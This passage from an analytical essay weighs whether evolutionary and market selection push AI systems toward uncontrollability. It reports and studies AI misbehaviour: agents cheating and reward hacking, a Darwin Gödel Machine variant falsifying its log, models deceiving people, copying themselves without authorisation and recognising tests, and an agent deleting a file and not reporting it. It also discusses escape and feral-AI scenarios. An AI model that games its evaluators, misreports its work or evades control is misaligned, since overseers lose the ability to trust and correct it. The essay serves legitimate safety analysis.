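Boudry and Friederich compare human control over AI's evolution to domestication. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is still fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Domestication can also reverse the usual effects of natural selection. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

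Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, however. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call such systems domesticated because people would still control which ones get copied. They claim only that selection by people doesn't favour self-preservation and power-seeking by default.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply in an appendix. Companies must choose whatever keeps them competitive, so they may have little real control over AI. A developer who breeds out a selfish trait may lose customers to one who leaves it in. People may also come to depend so heavily on an AI that they can't withdraw it after discovering the trait.

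Boudry and Friederich answer by pointing to aircraft and nuclear power, which both became safer despite commercial and national competition. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They grant that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and is harder to understand, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular. The comparison seems weakest where customers can't see the failure, since a plane crash is public but an AI agent may hide a mistake from its buyer. Market data is needed to show whether buyers reward safer AI.

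Boudry and Friederich add that even escaped AIs might not evolve blindly, because they could plan their own development. This supports their point about natural selection, but it does not reassure people who want to stay in control.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a new version of the evolutionary warning in the journal PNAS. According to their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, with its parasites and hyper-parasites.

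The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral animals. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine is "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario, but Boudry points out that people chose its benchmarks and that its agents don't reproduce outside the experiment. Boudry seems right about this system. Some of its fitness is emergent, because lineages that are easy to edit last longer, but the developers can still stop all copying at any time.

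Müller and colleagues also argue that an AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release about the paper, they give the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple but manipulates the mammals it infects. They add that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later take resources that people need.

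They propose three kinds of safeguard:

- Restrict the replication of AI systems.
- Treat model variants as genetic material.
- Change selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become a disadvantage.

Treating variants as genetic material would presumably mean controlling who may hold, alter and pass them on, much as laboratories do with dangerous microbes. Above all, Müller and colleagues want people to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Developers could keep such control over a search inside one company, but it is probably impossible for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall every copy. Rana and Singh proposed the risk assessment described earlier to make the difference between the two scenarios measurable.

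### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for milk, fur and the size of corn stalks, none of which affected the farmers' ability to control reproduction. AI developers select for intelligence, and people can control other species because they are more intelligent. A more intelligent AI may therefore be better at getting past its restrictions.

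Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades. These programs now far outplay any grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. Boudry expects a drive for self-preservation or dominance to appear only if someone programs it directly or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

The example shows that a system can become far better at a task without becoming harder to control. But chess programs have no information about the people who run them. Boudry and Friederich write that these programs lack situational awareness, an understanding of what they are and how people trained them, and that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI that has it. An agent that understands its tests could also learn how to get around them, so chess is a poor guide to such agents. In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and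 colleagues pointed to the trade-off between usefulness and controllability mentioned earlier, but didn't address chess.

A standard formula from quantitative genetics shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. Let $c$ be how controllable a variant is and $k$ how capable it is. In one round of selection, average controllability changes by

$$\Delta \bar c = \beta_c \,\mathrm{Var}(c) + \beta_k \,\mathrm{Cov}(c,k).$$

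Here $\beta_c$ and $\beta_k$ are the strengths of selection for controllability and for capability. $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ measures how much variants differ in controllability, and $\mathrm{Cov}(c,k)$ measures whether more capable variants tend to be more or less controllable; both include only inherited differences.

In cows, the covariance between milk yield and controllability is presumably near zero, so selecting for milk doesn't change controllability. Müller and colleagues in effect claim that the covariance between capability and controllability is negative for AI. If that covariance is −0.3, the variance of controllability is 1, and selection for capability has strength 1, developers must select for controllability with a strength above 0.3 to keep it from declining. Boudry in effect claims that the covariance is near zero and that developers already select for obedience. If so, controllability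 should rise.

The sign of the covariance may well differ between systems. In the experiments described earlier, the workflow with the best coding score refused far fewer malicious requests than the original, while a lineage of research agents cheated less often as it improved. A developer could estimate the covariance by testing all the variants in an archive for capability and for a trait such as willingness to stop when told. The estimate would be too optimistic if some variants obeyed only during tests.

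### Foxes and bees

Both sides can find support in the history of breeding. The tame foxes mentioned earlier are the best evidence that selection can make animals easier to control. Ecoffet and colleagues also mention dogs, which people bred from wolves. They take these cases as evidence that breeders can reshape what an open-ended process has produced.

Their counterexample is "killer bees", aggressive honeybees that resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. African bees brought to Brazil for breeding escaped, mated with local bees and spread without anyone choosing which colonies reproduced.

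The fox breeders selected for the trait they needed for safety and kept control of reproduction, while the bee breeders selected for higher output and lost control. An evolutionary search can combine features of both, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it selected for output but kept its agents in a sandbox. To imitate the fox experiment, a developer must also select for safety.

Two well-known cases can't show how often breeding goes wrong. The fox experiment is also easier than the AI problem in one respect, because a fox presumably can't work out that it should fake calmness until it has bred, whereas an AI agent might recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test.

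### Many breeders with different aims

In the fox experiment, one group of researchers controlled all the breeding, whereas many people already select among AI models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but other people can then modify the model and select for engagement, evasion of filters or usefulness in attacks.

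Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way, with countless farmers and dog owners producing the old crop varieties and breeds, often without meaning to. Dog owners wanted different things, so they produced many kinds of dog. Diverse aims should similarly make all AIs less likely to converge on one selfish type.

An invented example shows how both could be partly right. Suppose 1% of agents in a public pool work around restrictions. Careful users copy such an agent half as readily as any other, and careless users copy it twice as readily. Each group makes half of the new copies, which replace the old pool. If $x$ is the share of agents that work around restrictions, the share in the next round is

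$$x' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2-x} + \frac{2x}{1+x}\right).$$

The trait's share passes 25% after 19 rounds and eventually levels off at 50%. The trait spreads widely, as Müller and colleagues fear, even though careful users dislike it as strongly as careless users like it. But it never takes over, which is what Boudry expects.

But the result depends on how much of the copying careless users do. If they make 60% of the copies, the share levels off at 80%. If they make two thirds or more, careful users can't keep any other kind of agent in the pool in the long run. Careless users could come to make that many copies if agents that ignore restrictions get more done and the businesses using them grow faster, the competitive pressure that worries Hendrycks. If careful and careless users stopped sharing a pool, each group would end up with its own kind of agent.

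Boudry also objects to calling such traits selfish. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and the harm came from their desire for profit, not from blind evolution. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for higher THC content. Boudry finds that question as unhelpful as saying that poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy. His description is more useful for deciding what to do, because a regulator can fine a company or ban a product. But the product is just as harmful under his description, which assumes that people control selection and leaves open which people do.

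### Deception

Müller and colleagues argue that deception undermines breeding because breeders can't select safe systems if they can't tell which ones are safe. They say that models already deceive people and keep hidden triggers despite ordinary safety measures. Boudry attributes most apparent deception to imitation, because a model trained on human writing will play a rogue AI if the situation resembles a story about one, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Evolution could be responsible only if deceptive models left more descendants over many generations, and Boudry thinks they currently leave fewer because developers retrain models that deceive.

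In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that the system might use this leverage to gain other abilities, including replication. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that real deception requires the deceiver to have something at stake. A moth with false markings needs no conscious intention, but its genes spread if the markings fool a predator. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

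Boudry may be right that an ordinary chatbot has no stake in deception, but variants in an evolutionary search can have one if they can fool their evaluator. The Avida organisms that recognised their test had no intentions, yet fooling it affected how many copies they left. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the variant that falsified its log got the highest score in its run.

Avida also weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply to the idea that a selfish AI might hide its motives to avoid being weeded out. They say this idea comes close to assuming the selfishness it is supposed to explain. The Avida organisms had no hidden motive to begin with, but the researcher's filter came to favour the ones that fooled it. Avida is only partly a breeder scenario, though, because its organisms copied themselves between tests. Boudry and Friederich are also right that nobody has shown the same process gradually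 producing a desire for power.

Boudry largely accepts Müller and colleagues' earlier point that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, but adds that breeders worked this way for millennia before anyone understood genes. But Boudry and Friederich note that new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. A widely copied AI agent might be harder to withdraw than a bad potato variety, which people could stop planting.

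### How close AI is to going feral

Müller and colleagues point out that AI models have copied themselves in tests, sometimes without authorisation. They acknowledge that the models did not evolve this ability but say that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry still considers that scenario distant. The tests show only that a system can copy itself. For AI to evolve in the wild, copies would also have to keep finding computing power, avoid removal and pass on useful changes for many generations.

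The history of domestic animals does not clearly show what would happen if an AI escaped. The review *Getting Back to Nature* (2019) notes that domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, yet some have gone feral. A commenter on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves because they still carry traits that people selected. An escaped AI might likewise keep some of its trained obedience. But if obedience led to fewer copies, selection would gradually remove it, and nobody knows how quickly.

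The two sides also disagree about an analogy with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues ask whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that Boudry misread them, and that they meant people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble. If he is right, there is more reason to worry about control, because regulators can't block routes they haven't thought of.

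Even if feral AI appears, Boudry doesn't expect it to destroy humanity, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. Boudry notes in a footnote that our own ancestors were an exception and wiped out several species of large animals. But feral AIs, Boudry argues, would have to compete with domesticated AIs defending people, which those ancestors did not. This defence would work only if the domesticated AIs were reliable and didn't share the weaknesses that had let the feral ones escape.

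### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Both sides accept that blind evolution of AI in the open world would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though the two sides disagree about how much precaution the remaining uncertainty justifies. Both sides also agree that breeding can meet Lewontin's conditions while people stay in control, so those conditions can't settle the dispute.

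Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, because competition constrains what people choose, while Boudry and Friederich consider the distinction essential for predicting which traits will spread. They could agree on every fact about a market and still describe it differently. A similar dispute is whether a model's false statement counts as "deception" when the model has nothing to gain.

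The factual disagreements are more useful for a safety plan:

| Question | Hendrycks or Müller and colleagues | Boudry or Boudry and Friederich | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does selecting for capability make AI harder to control? | Yes | Not by itself | Tests of both traits across many saved variants |
| Do users with different aims spread the same unsafe traits? | Competition pushes them that way | Different aims should produce different kinds of AI | Safety tests of the public models that people copy most |
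| Do deceptive variants leave more descendants? | They can | Developers select against them | Comparisons of kept and rejected variants |
| Could self-copying AI sustain itself outside human control? | Perhaps soon | Probably not soon | Copies that survive and change outside tests |

A small laboratory could begin to answer the questions about capability and deception using the archive of a coding-agent search, if the archive included the rejected variants. But most such searches leave the language model unchanged and evolve only the agent's tools and prompts. Müller and colleagues are mainly concerned about systems in which intelligence itself is under selection, and a reassuring result from these agents might not apply there.

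## Estimating what lab evolution adds to market selection

AI systems would face selection even if no laboratory ran an evolutionary search. Companies withdraw models that lose customers, users recommend the assistants they like, and developers copy whatever works for their rivals. The risk from a lab project is therefore only what it adds to the risk from market selection. This added risk can be negative if the project's products are safer than the ones they displace.

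### The quantity to estimate

Let $R_M$ be the harm to expect over a year when only market selection acts on AI systems, and $R_{LM}$ the harm when developers also use lab evolution. The added risk is

$$\Delta R = R_{LM} - R_M.$$

With or without lab evolution, developers still train models in the ordinary way and sell them. If we compared an evolved agent with no agent at all, we would attribute risks to lab evolution that any agent brings.

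For a single unsafe trait, a rough breakdown is

$$\Delta R \approx D + u\,N\,H\,(x_L - x_M).$$

Here $D$ is the harm done during the search, for example by a variant that escapes its sandbox. $N$ is the number of times people use AI products in the year, $u$ is the share of that use that evolved products take over, and $H$ is the average harm per use of a product with the trait. The share of products with the trait is $x_L$ among evolved products and $x_M$ among the products they displace. Suppose there are 10 million uses, evolved products take over a tenth of them, and 3% of evolved products have the trait, compared with 1% of the products they displace. People will then use an unsafe product 20,000 more times. If the developer never releases anything, $u$ is zero and only $D$ remains.

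People may also give a more capable agent riskier jobs, which raises $H$. This increase counts toward the added risk, but any method that produced an equally capable agent would cause it too.

### How the two kinds of selection compare

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, which is one gauge of how fast market selection moves. In the lab, the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 variants in two weeks.

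| | Lab evolution | Market selection |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whatever raises the evaluator's score | Whatever attracts and keeps paying users |
| Strength | High, and the developer can adjust it | Noisy between companies, nearly total when a company replaces its main model |
| Rounds per month | About 170 iterations, each adding at most one variant | About 0.4 |
| Number of variants | 80 in one run, potentially thousands | Dozens of leading models, 1.86 million public ones on Hugging Face |
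| Fidelity of inheritance | Exact copies of code, plus an edit | Loose, since rivals imitate ideas and developers retrain models |
| Exposure to the public | None before release | Up to hundreds of millions of people |
| Who can stop it | The developer | The developer of a hosted model, but nobody once the weights are public |

Lab searches could become much larger. Lo and Zhao compare evolution to OpenAI's search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours and built on each other's promising results. Those agents were looking for a proof, not rewriting themselves, but a developer could use as much computing power to evolve agents.

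Market selection between companies is probably noisier. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) simulated a market in which five users at a time chose a system, asked it a question and updated their preferences according to whether the answer was correct. Some models' market share fell close to zero and then recovered. Such swings could easily outweigh the effect of a slightly better or worse trait.

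Fidelity matters because a trait that is lost in copying can't accumulate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Working examples passed the habit on much better than descriptions did. Lab variants inherit working code, while rival companies often have only a description, so traits probably persist better in the lab.

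### What simulated customers reward

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

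The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback. "Extra wins" means how many percentage points above 50% a model's win rate was in contests against the untrained model.

| Task and harmful content | Qwen: extra wins | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: extra wins | Llama: harmful messages |
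|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both methods.

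The paper's headline figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. The sales figure is for Llama trained only on winning pitches, while the deception figure is for Llama trained with text feedback. Under the first method, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The increases are also relative, so the largest, 188.6% more disinformation, means that about 3 more posts in every 100 contained it.

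El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but doesn't show whether people would keep buying from a seller who misled them. The simulated customers saw only the pitch and never received the product, so the seller faced no penalty for a false claim.

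The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of training itself. When Qwen trained only on winning pitches, its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point, but its misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Selection for sales is unlikely to explain this increase, since sales barely rose. Training on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices.

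### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A similar case occurred in a real market in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

User approval influenced both the training of this version and the decision to launch it. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users.

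The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

This episode is good evidence that user approval can favour a harmful trait and get it past a developer's own testers. It is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI was choosing between its own versions. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for how strongly users preferred the new version, so outsiders cannot calculate the trait's advantage. The episode also shows how quickly a company can undo selection on a hosted model. If OpenAI had published the weights, people who liked the flattery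 could have kept using and copying that version.

### How much released models cheat

The largest public comparison of cheating by released models is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, then didn't report it.

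Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and four models with public weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The scores are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

Such large differences give market selection something to act on, but they don't show whether it favors models that cheat more or models that cheat less. To find out, we would need to know how much people use each model and whether cheating affects their choice. Customers may not notice the cheating. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), models that had tried to cheat did not consistently admit it when asked.

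Judging by the scores, developers may also be reducing cheating between releases. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, ten points more than Opus 5.5, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. These figures are consistent with Will Rinehart's argument, cited by Boudry, that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment. But the Google models may differ in size and price as well as age. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a different test, in which three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. Those rates show no clear trend.

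### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a simple formula for how far selection will move a trait in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

The selection differential $S$ is the average trait of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, $h^2$, is the fraction of that difference passed on to the offspring, and the response, $R$, is the resulting change in the average. Suppose the variants in a search behave harmfully 20% of the time on average, but the ones chosen as parents do so 26% of the time. If heritability is 0.5, the next generation will average 23%.

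Calculating $S$ for the market requires each model's share of use as well as Gray Swan's scores. For example, three hypothetical models that cheat in 1%, 10% and 60% of runs have an average cheating rate of 23.7%. If they have 50%, 40% and 10% of all use, respectively, the average weighted by use is 10.5%, so $S$ is about −13 points and selection favours honesty. If the shares of the most and least honest models are swapped, $S$ is about +10 points.

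Selection on one trait can also change another trait that offspring inherit with it, which breeders call a correlated response. The formula given earlier for capability and controllability includes this effect.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration in software. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Agents paid for wrong answers in one market and only for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote in the other. In a neutral version, the researchers randomly chose which two agents to remove each round and which agents' prompts to copy.

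| Average of ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fines wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charges per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nothing there penalised accurate answers. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The researchers never told the agents how payment worked or gave them any feedback, so the agents could not have been deliberately exploiting the market. The collapse also took surprisingly little copying, since the market replaced about two agents per round, or 50 in all, which is two and a half times the population.

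Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew were linked, and only the prompts evolved, so the experiment doesn't show how often safety is tied to something buyers pay for. It does show that a market can reduce safety even if nobody intends it and customers don't prefer unsafe products.

The breeder's equation has limits in software, partly because measured scores are noisy. Suppose variants differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 40%, and children inherit their parent's ability exactly. If each variant attempts 10 tasks, luck accounts for most of the differences in score, and heritability is only about 0.29. With 60 tasks, heritability rises to about 0.71. A developer who tests each variant on more tasks therefore makes selection more effective for whichever traits raise the score.

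A larger problem is that language models don't make random changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses the full Price equation, which includes a term that the shorter version in the previous section leaves out:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,(z'-z)]}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is selection, as before. In the second, $z'$ is the average trait among a variant's offspring, so this term measures how much offspring tend to differ from their parents.

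In the neutral version of the arithmetic experiment, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, apparently because rewriting made the prompts more elaborate. There were only ten runs, so this rise could still be chance. If the rise was real, selection in the token market reduced accuracy by more than the 27-point drop from start to finish, since accuracy ended 57 points lower there than in the neutral version.

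Among the leading commercial models, the second term may well be larger. When Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, measured cheating fell by ten points, and no customers had to switch companies. The breeder's equation can describe one round of selection after the fact, and perhaps predict the next round of small edits to a scaffold. It shouldn't be used to forecast 50 rounds or the effect of retraining a model.

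### Fifty rounds against five

The number of rounds makes a large difference even when the advantage per round is small. Suppose a variant with an unsafe trait leaves 5% more descendants per round than one without it. After 50 successive rounds, the odds of having the trait (the ratio of variants with it to variants without it) have grown by a factor of

$$1.05^{50} \approx 11.5,$$

and after 5 rounds by a factor of

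$$1.05^{5} \approx 1.28.$$

If 1% of variants have the trait at first, its share grows to 1.3% after 5 rounds and 10.4% after 50. Five rounds is about the number of major updates GPT-4o received in a year. A laboratory could run 50 full generations in weeks.

Market selection could match the laboratory's 50 rounds in five rounds if the trait's advantage were 63% per round. That is plausible when a company decides which model all its customers will use, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Nobody seems to have measured how fast selection between companies works. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users copying the assistants that do best. It identifies where such a population would end up but does not estimate how long that would take.

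However, a developer can make lab evolution select against the unsafe trait by penalising it in the score, and can add containment by keeping variants in the laboratory or testing them before release. The next table combines lab and market selection. It assumes that 1% of variants have the trait at first, that evolved products replace all others, and that they then go through the same five market rounds, each of which favours the trait by 5%.

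| Lab evolution over 50 rounds | Unsafe share after lab and market selection | After market selection alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trait by 5%, no release test | 12.9% | 1.3% | +11.6 |
| Favours the trait by 5%, a release test removes 90% of unsafe variants | 1.5% | 1.3% | +0.2 |
| Favours the trait by 5%, nothing leaves the laboratory | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Penalises the trait equally, no release test | 0.1% | 1.3% | −1.2 |

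A good release test almost cancels the effect of 50 bad rounds. But if ordinary products had to pass the same test, only 0.13% of them would be unsafe, and lab evolution would again increase the risk, by about 1.3 percentage points.

Lab evolution can remove at most the 1.3% that market selection would have left, but it can add many times that. Without a release test, a developer would need to be about 91% sure that the search penalises the trait before the expected added risk fell to zero. This imbalance comes from assuming that the trait is rare. If the trait is already common, as cheating is in some of the models in Gray Swan's test, lab evolution could remove much more.

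Market selection would also be slow to correct a laboratory's mistake. If buyers avoided the trait as strongly as the lab evaluator had favoured it, undoing 50 lab rounds would take 50 market rounds, or ten years at five rounds a year. A recall would be much faster if the developer still controlled every copy.

Laboratories have one advantage over markets in choosing what selection favours. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each AI system's descendants get. If deceiving those people adds to a system's success, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement, which is easier in a laboratory than in a market where customers rely on impressions. Automatic scores can also be gamed, as the falsified log in the Darwin Gödel Machine shows.

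### How laboratory and market affect each other

The calculation treats the two as separate stages, but each can change how the other selects.

Competition influences what a laboratory tests for. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as the main selection pressure on AI models, because developers use them to decide what to deploy and fund, and high-scoring models gain more users and descendants. A company that is losing customers has reason to make its evaluator reward whatever they seem to want. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o did this within ordinary training. In an evolutionary search, the same reward would select for customer preferences as quickly as the laboratory could run each generation. With simulated customers like those in *Moloch's Bargain*, a developer would not have to wait for real ones and could run 50 rounds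 before selling anything.

Combining lab evolution with market selection looks more dangerous than either alone. A search over simulated customers removes the time that critics, journalists and regulators have to notice a problem between rounds in a slow market. The developer would also see approval rise throughout, and might mistake that for progress.

Evolved variants can also affect products that don't descend from them. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it was 12%. If customers' agents share work in this way, one unsafe product can raise the rate of cheating among the others, and the formula for added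 risk omits this effect. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a bad variant may not stop this kind of spread inside a laboratory either. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the shared record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the code still cheated. Developers who keep rejected candidates for auditing have another reason to hide them from the agents.

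The interaction can also reduce risk. A contained search may uncover a flaw that ordinary products share, which other developers can fix if they hear about it. A safer evolved product can displace a worse one, but only if customers want it. If safety makes the product slower or more expensive, market selection may undo some of the laboratory's safety improvements.

### Verdicts for different kinds of project

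A search that evolves only scaffolds in a sandbox and releases nothing probably adds very little risk, because the public is never exposed to the variants and the developer can stop all copying. This estimate no longer holds if the developer later trains a commercial model on the variants' outputs, because the variants' traits can then leave the laboratory even if the variants do not.

A developer that selects scaffolds only for performance and sells the best one probably raises risk, as the earlier experiment with coding workflows suggests. The increase could be close to zero with a strong release test, or large if the only test is the one the search optimised against.

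A search that also selects for safety could make the public safer than market selection alone would. This conclusion is the most uncertain, because it depends on a safety test that still works after many rounds of selection, and nobody has yet compared a product built this way with an ordinary one in real use. The case for selecting for safety is strongest where existing products often misbehave.

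Among projects whose developers keep control of their products, searches that reward user approval, engagement or sales deserve the most concern. *Moloch's Bargain* and the GPT-4o episode suggest that these rewards can favour dishonesty or flattery, and lab evolution would apply them over many more rounds of selection. Publishing any model's weights gives up control of the copies, so the added risk of publishing an evolved model depends on whether evolution made it worse.

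For the AI industry in late 2026, market selection probably matters more than lab evolution. Most AI systems that people use still come from ordinary training, so $u$, the share of use that evolved products have taken over, is small. That would change if evolutionary methods started to produce the leading commercial models.

A randomised trial could measure the risk that lab evolution adds. The developer would start every run with the same model and simple scaffold. Ten runs would improve the scaffold by evolutionary search and ten by ordinary engineering, with the same budget. All 20 products would have to pass the same release test. The developer would then assign them to consenting users at random, update both groups of products several times according to what those users preferred, and count harmful incidents per task. Adding a third group, evolved with randomly chosen parents, would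 let the developer separate the effect of selection from the language model's tendencies when it rewrites code.

Distinguishing a harm rate of 1.3% from one of 2.6% would take about 1,800 independent tasks per group. The tasks would not be fully independent, because agents from one run share ancestors. Pilgrim and colleagues count each run as a single observation for this reason. The trial would therefore need repeated searches, not just more tasks. At 2026 prices, the searches would cost far less than the engineering or the user trial.

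## Deciding how much safety effort it warrants

Nobody has run such a trial, so developers, funders and governments have to set safety budgets without knowing how much risk lab evolution adds. Researchers disagree about how soon safety work should start and whether open-ended search needs its own safety programme.

### What each side wants

Sheth and colleagues want dedicated safety research before open-ended agents go into use, but their paper gives three different deadlines. The deadline is deployment in the title, large-scale deployment in the abstract, and "further development" in their position statement. A laboratory that never releases its agents could continue under a deployment deadline but would have to stop under the strictest wording. The milder reading is probably right, since they tell critics that they don't want to constrain development broadly. They consider the problems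 with open-ended agents different in kind from those of ordinary models and doubt that existing safety frameworks alone can handle them.

Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation. Steels says in the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that AI developers will inevitably use evolution, probably soon. Boudry thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned but doesn't consider laboratory breeding an emergency.

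Rohin Shah gives a different opinion in Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, which summarises the 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues. Shah is glad of the paper, but expects the safety work needed for open-ended search to look very similar to that needed for general AI built by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Shah sees "differences in difficulty" rather than new kinds of problem. Ecoffet and colleagues argue for a separate safety agenda and think that some parts of the problem will probably need new approaches.

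### Whether to build AI-generating algorithms at all

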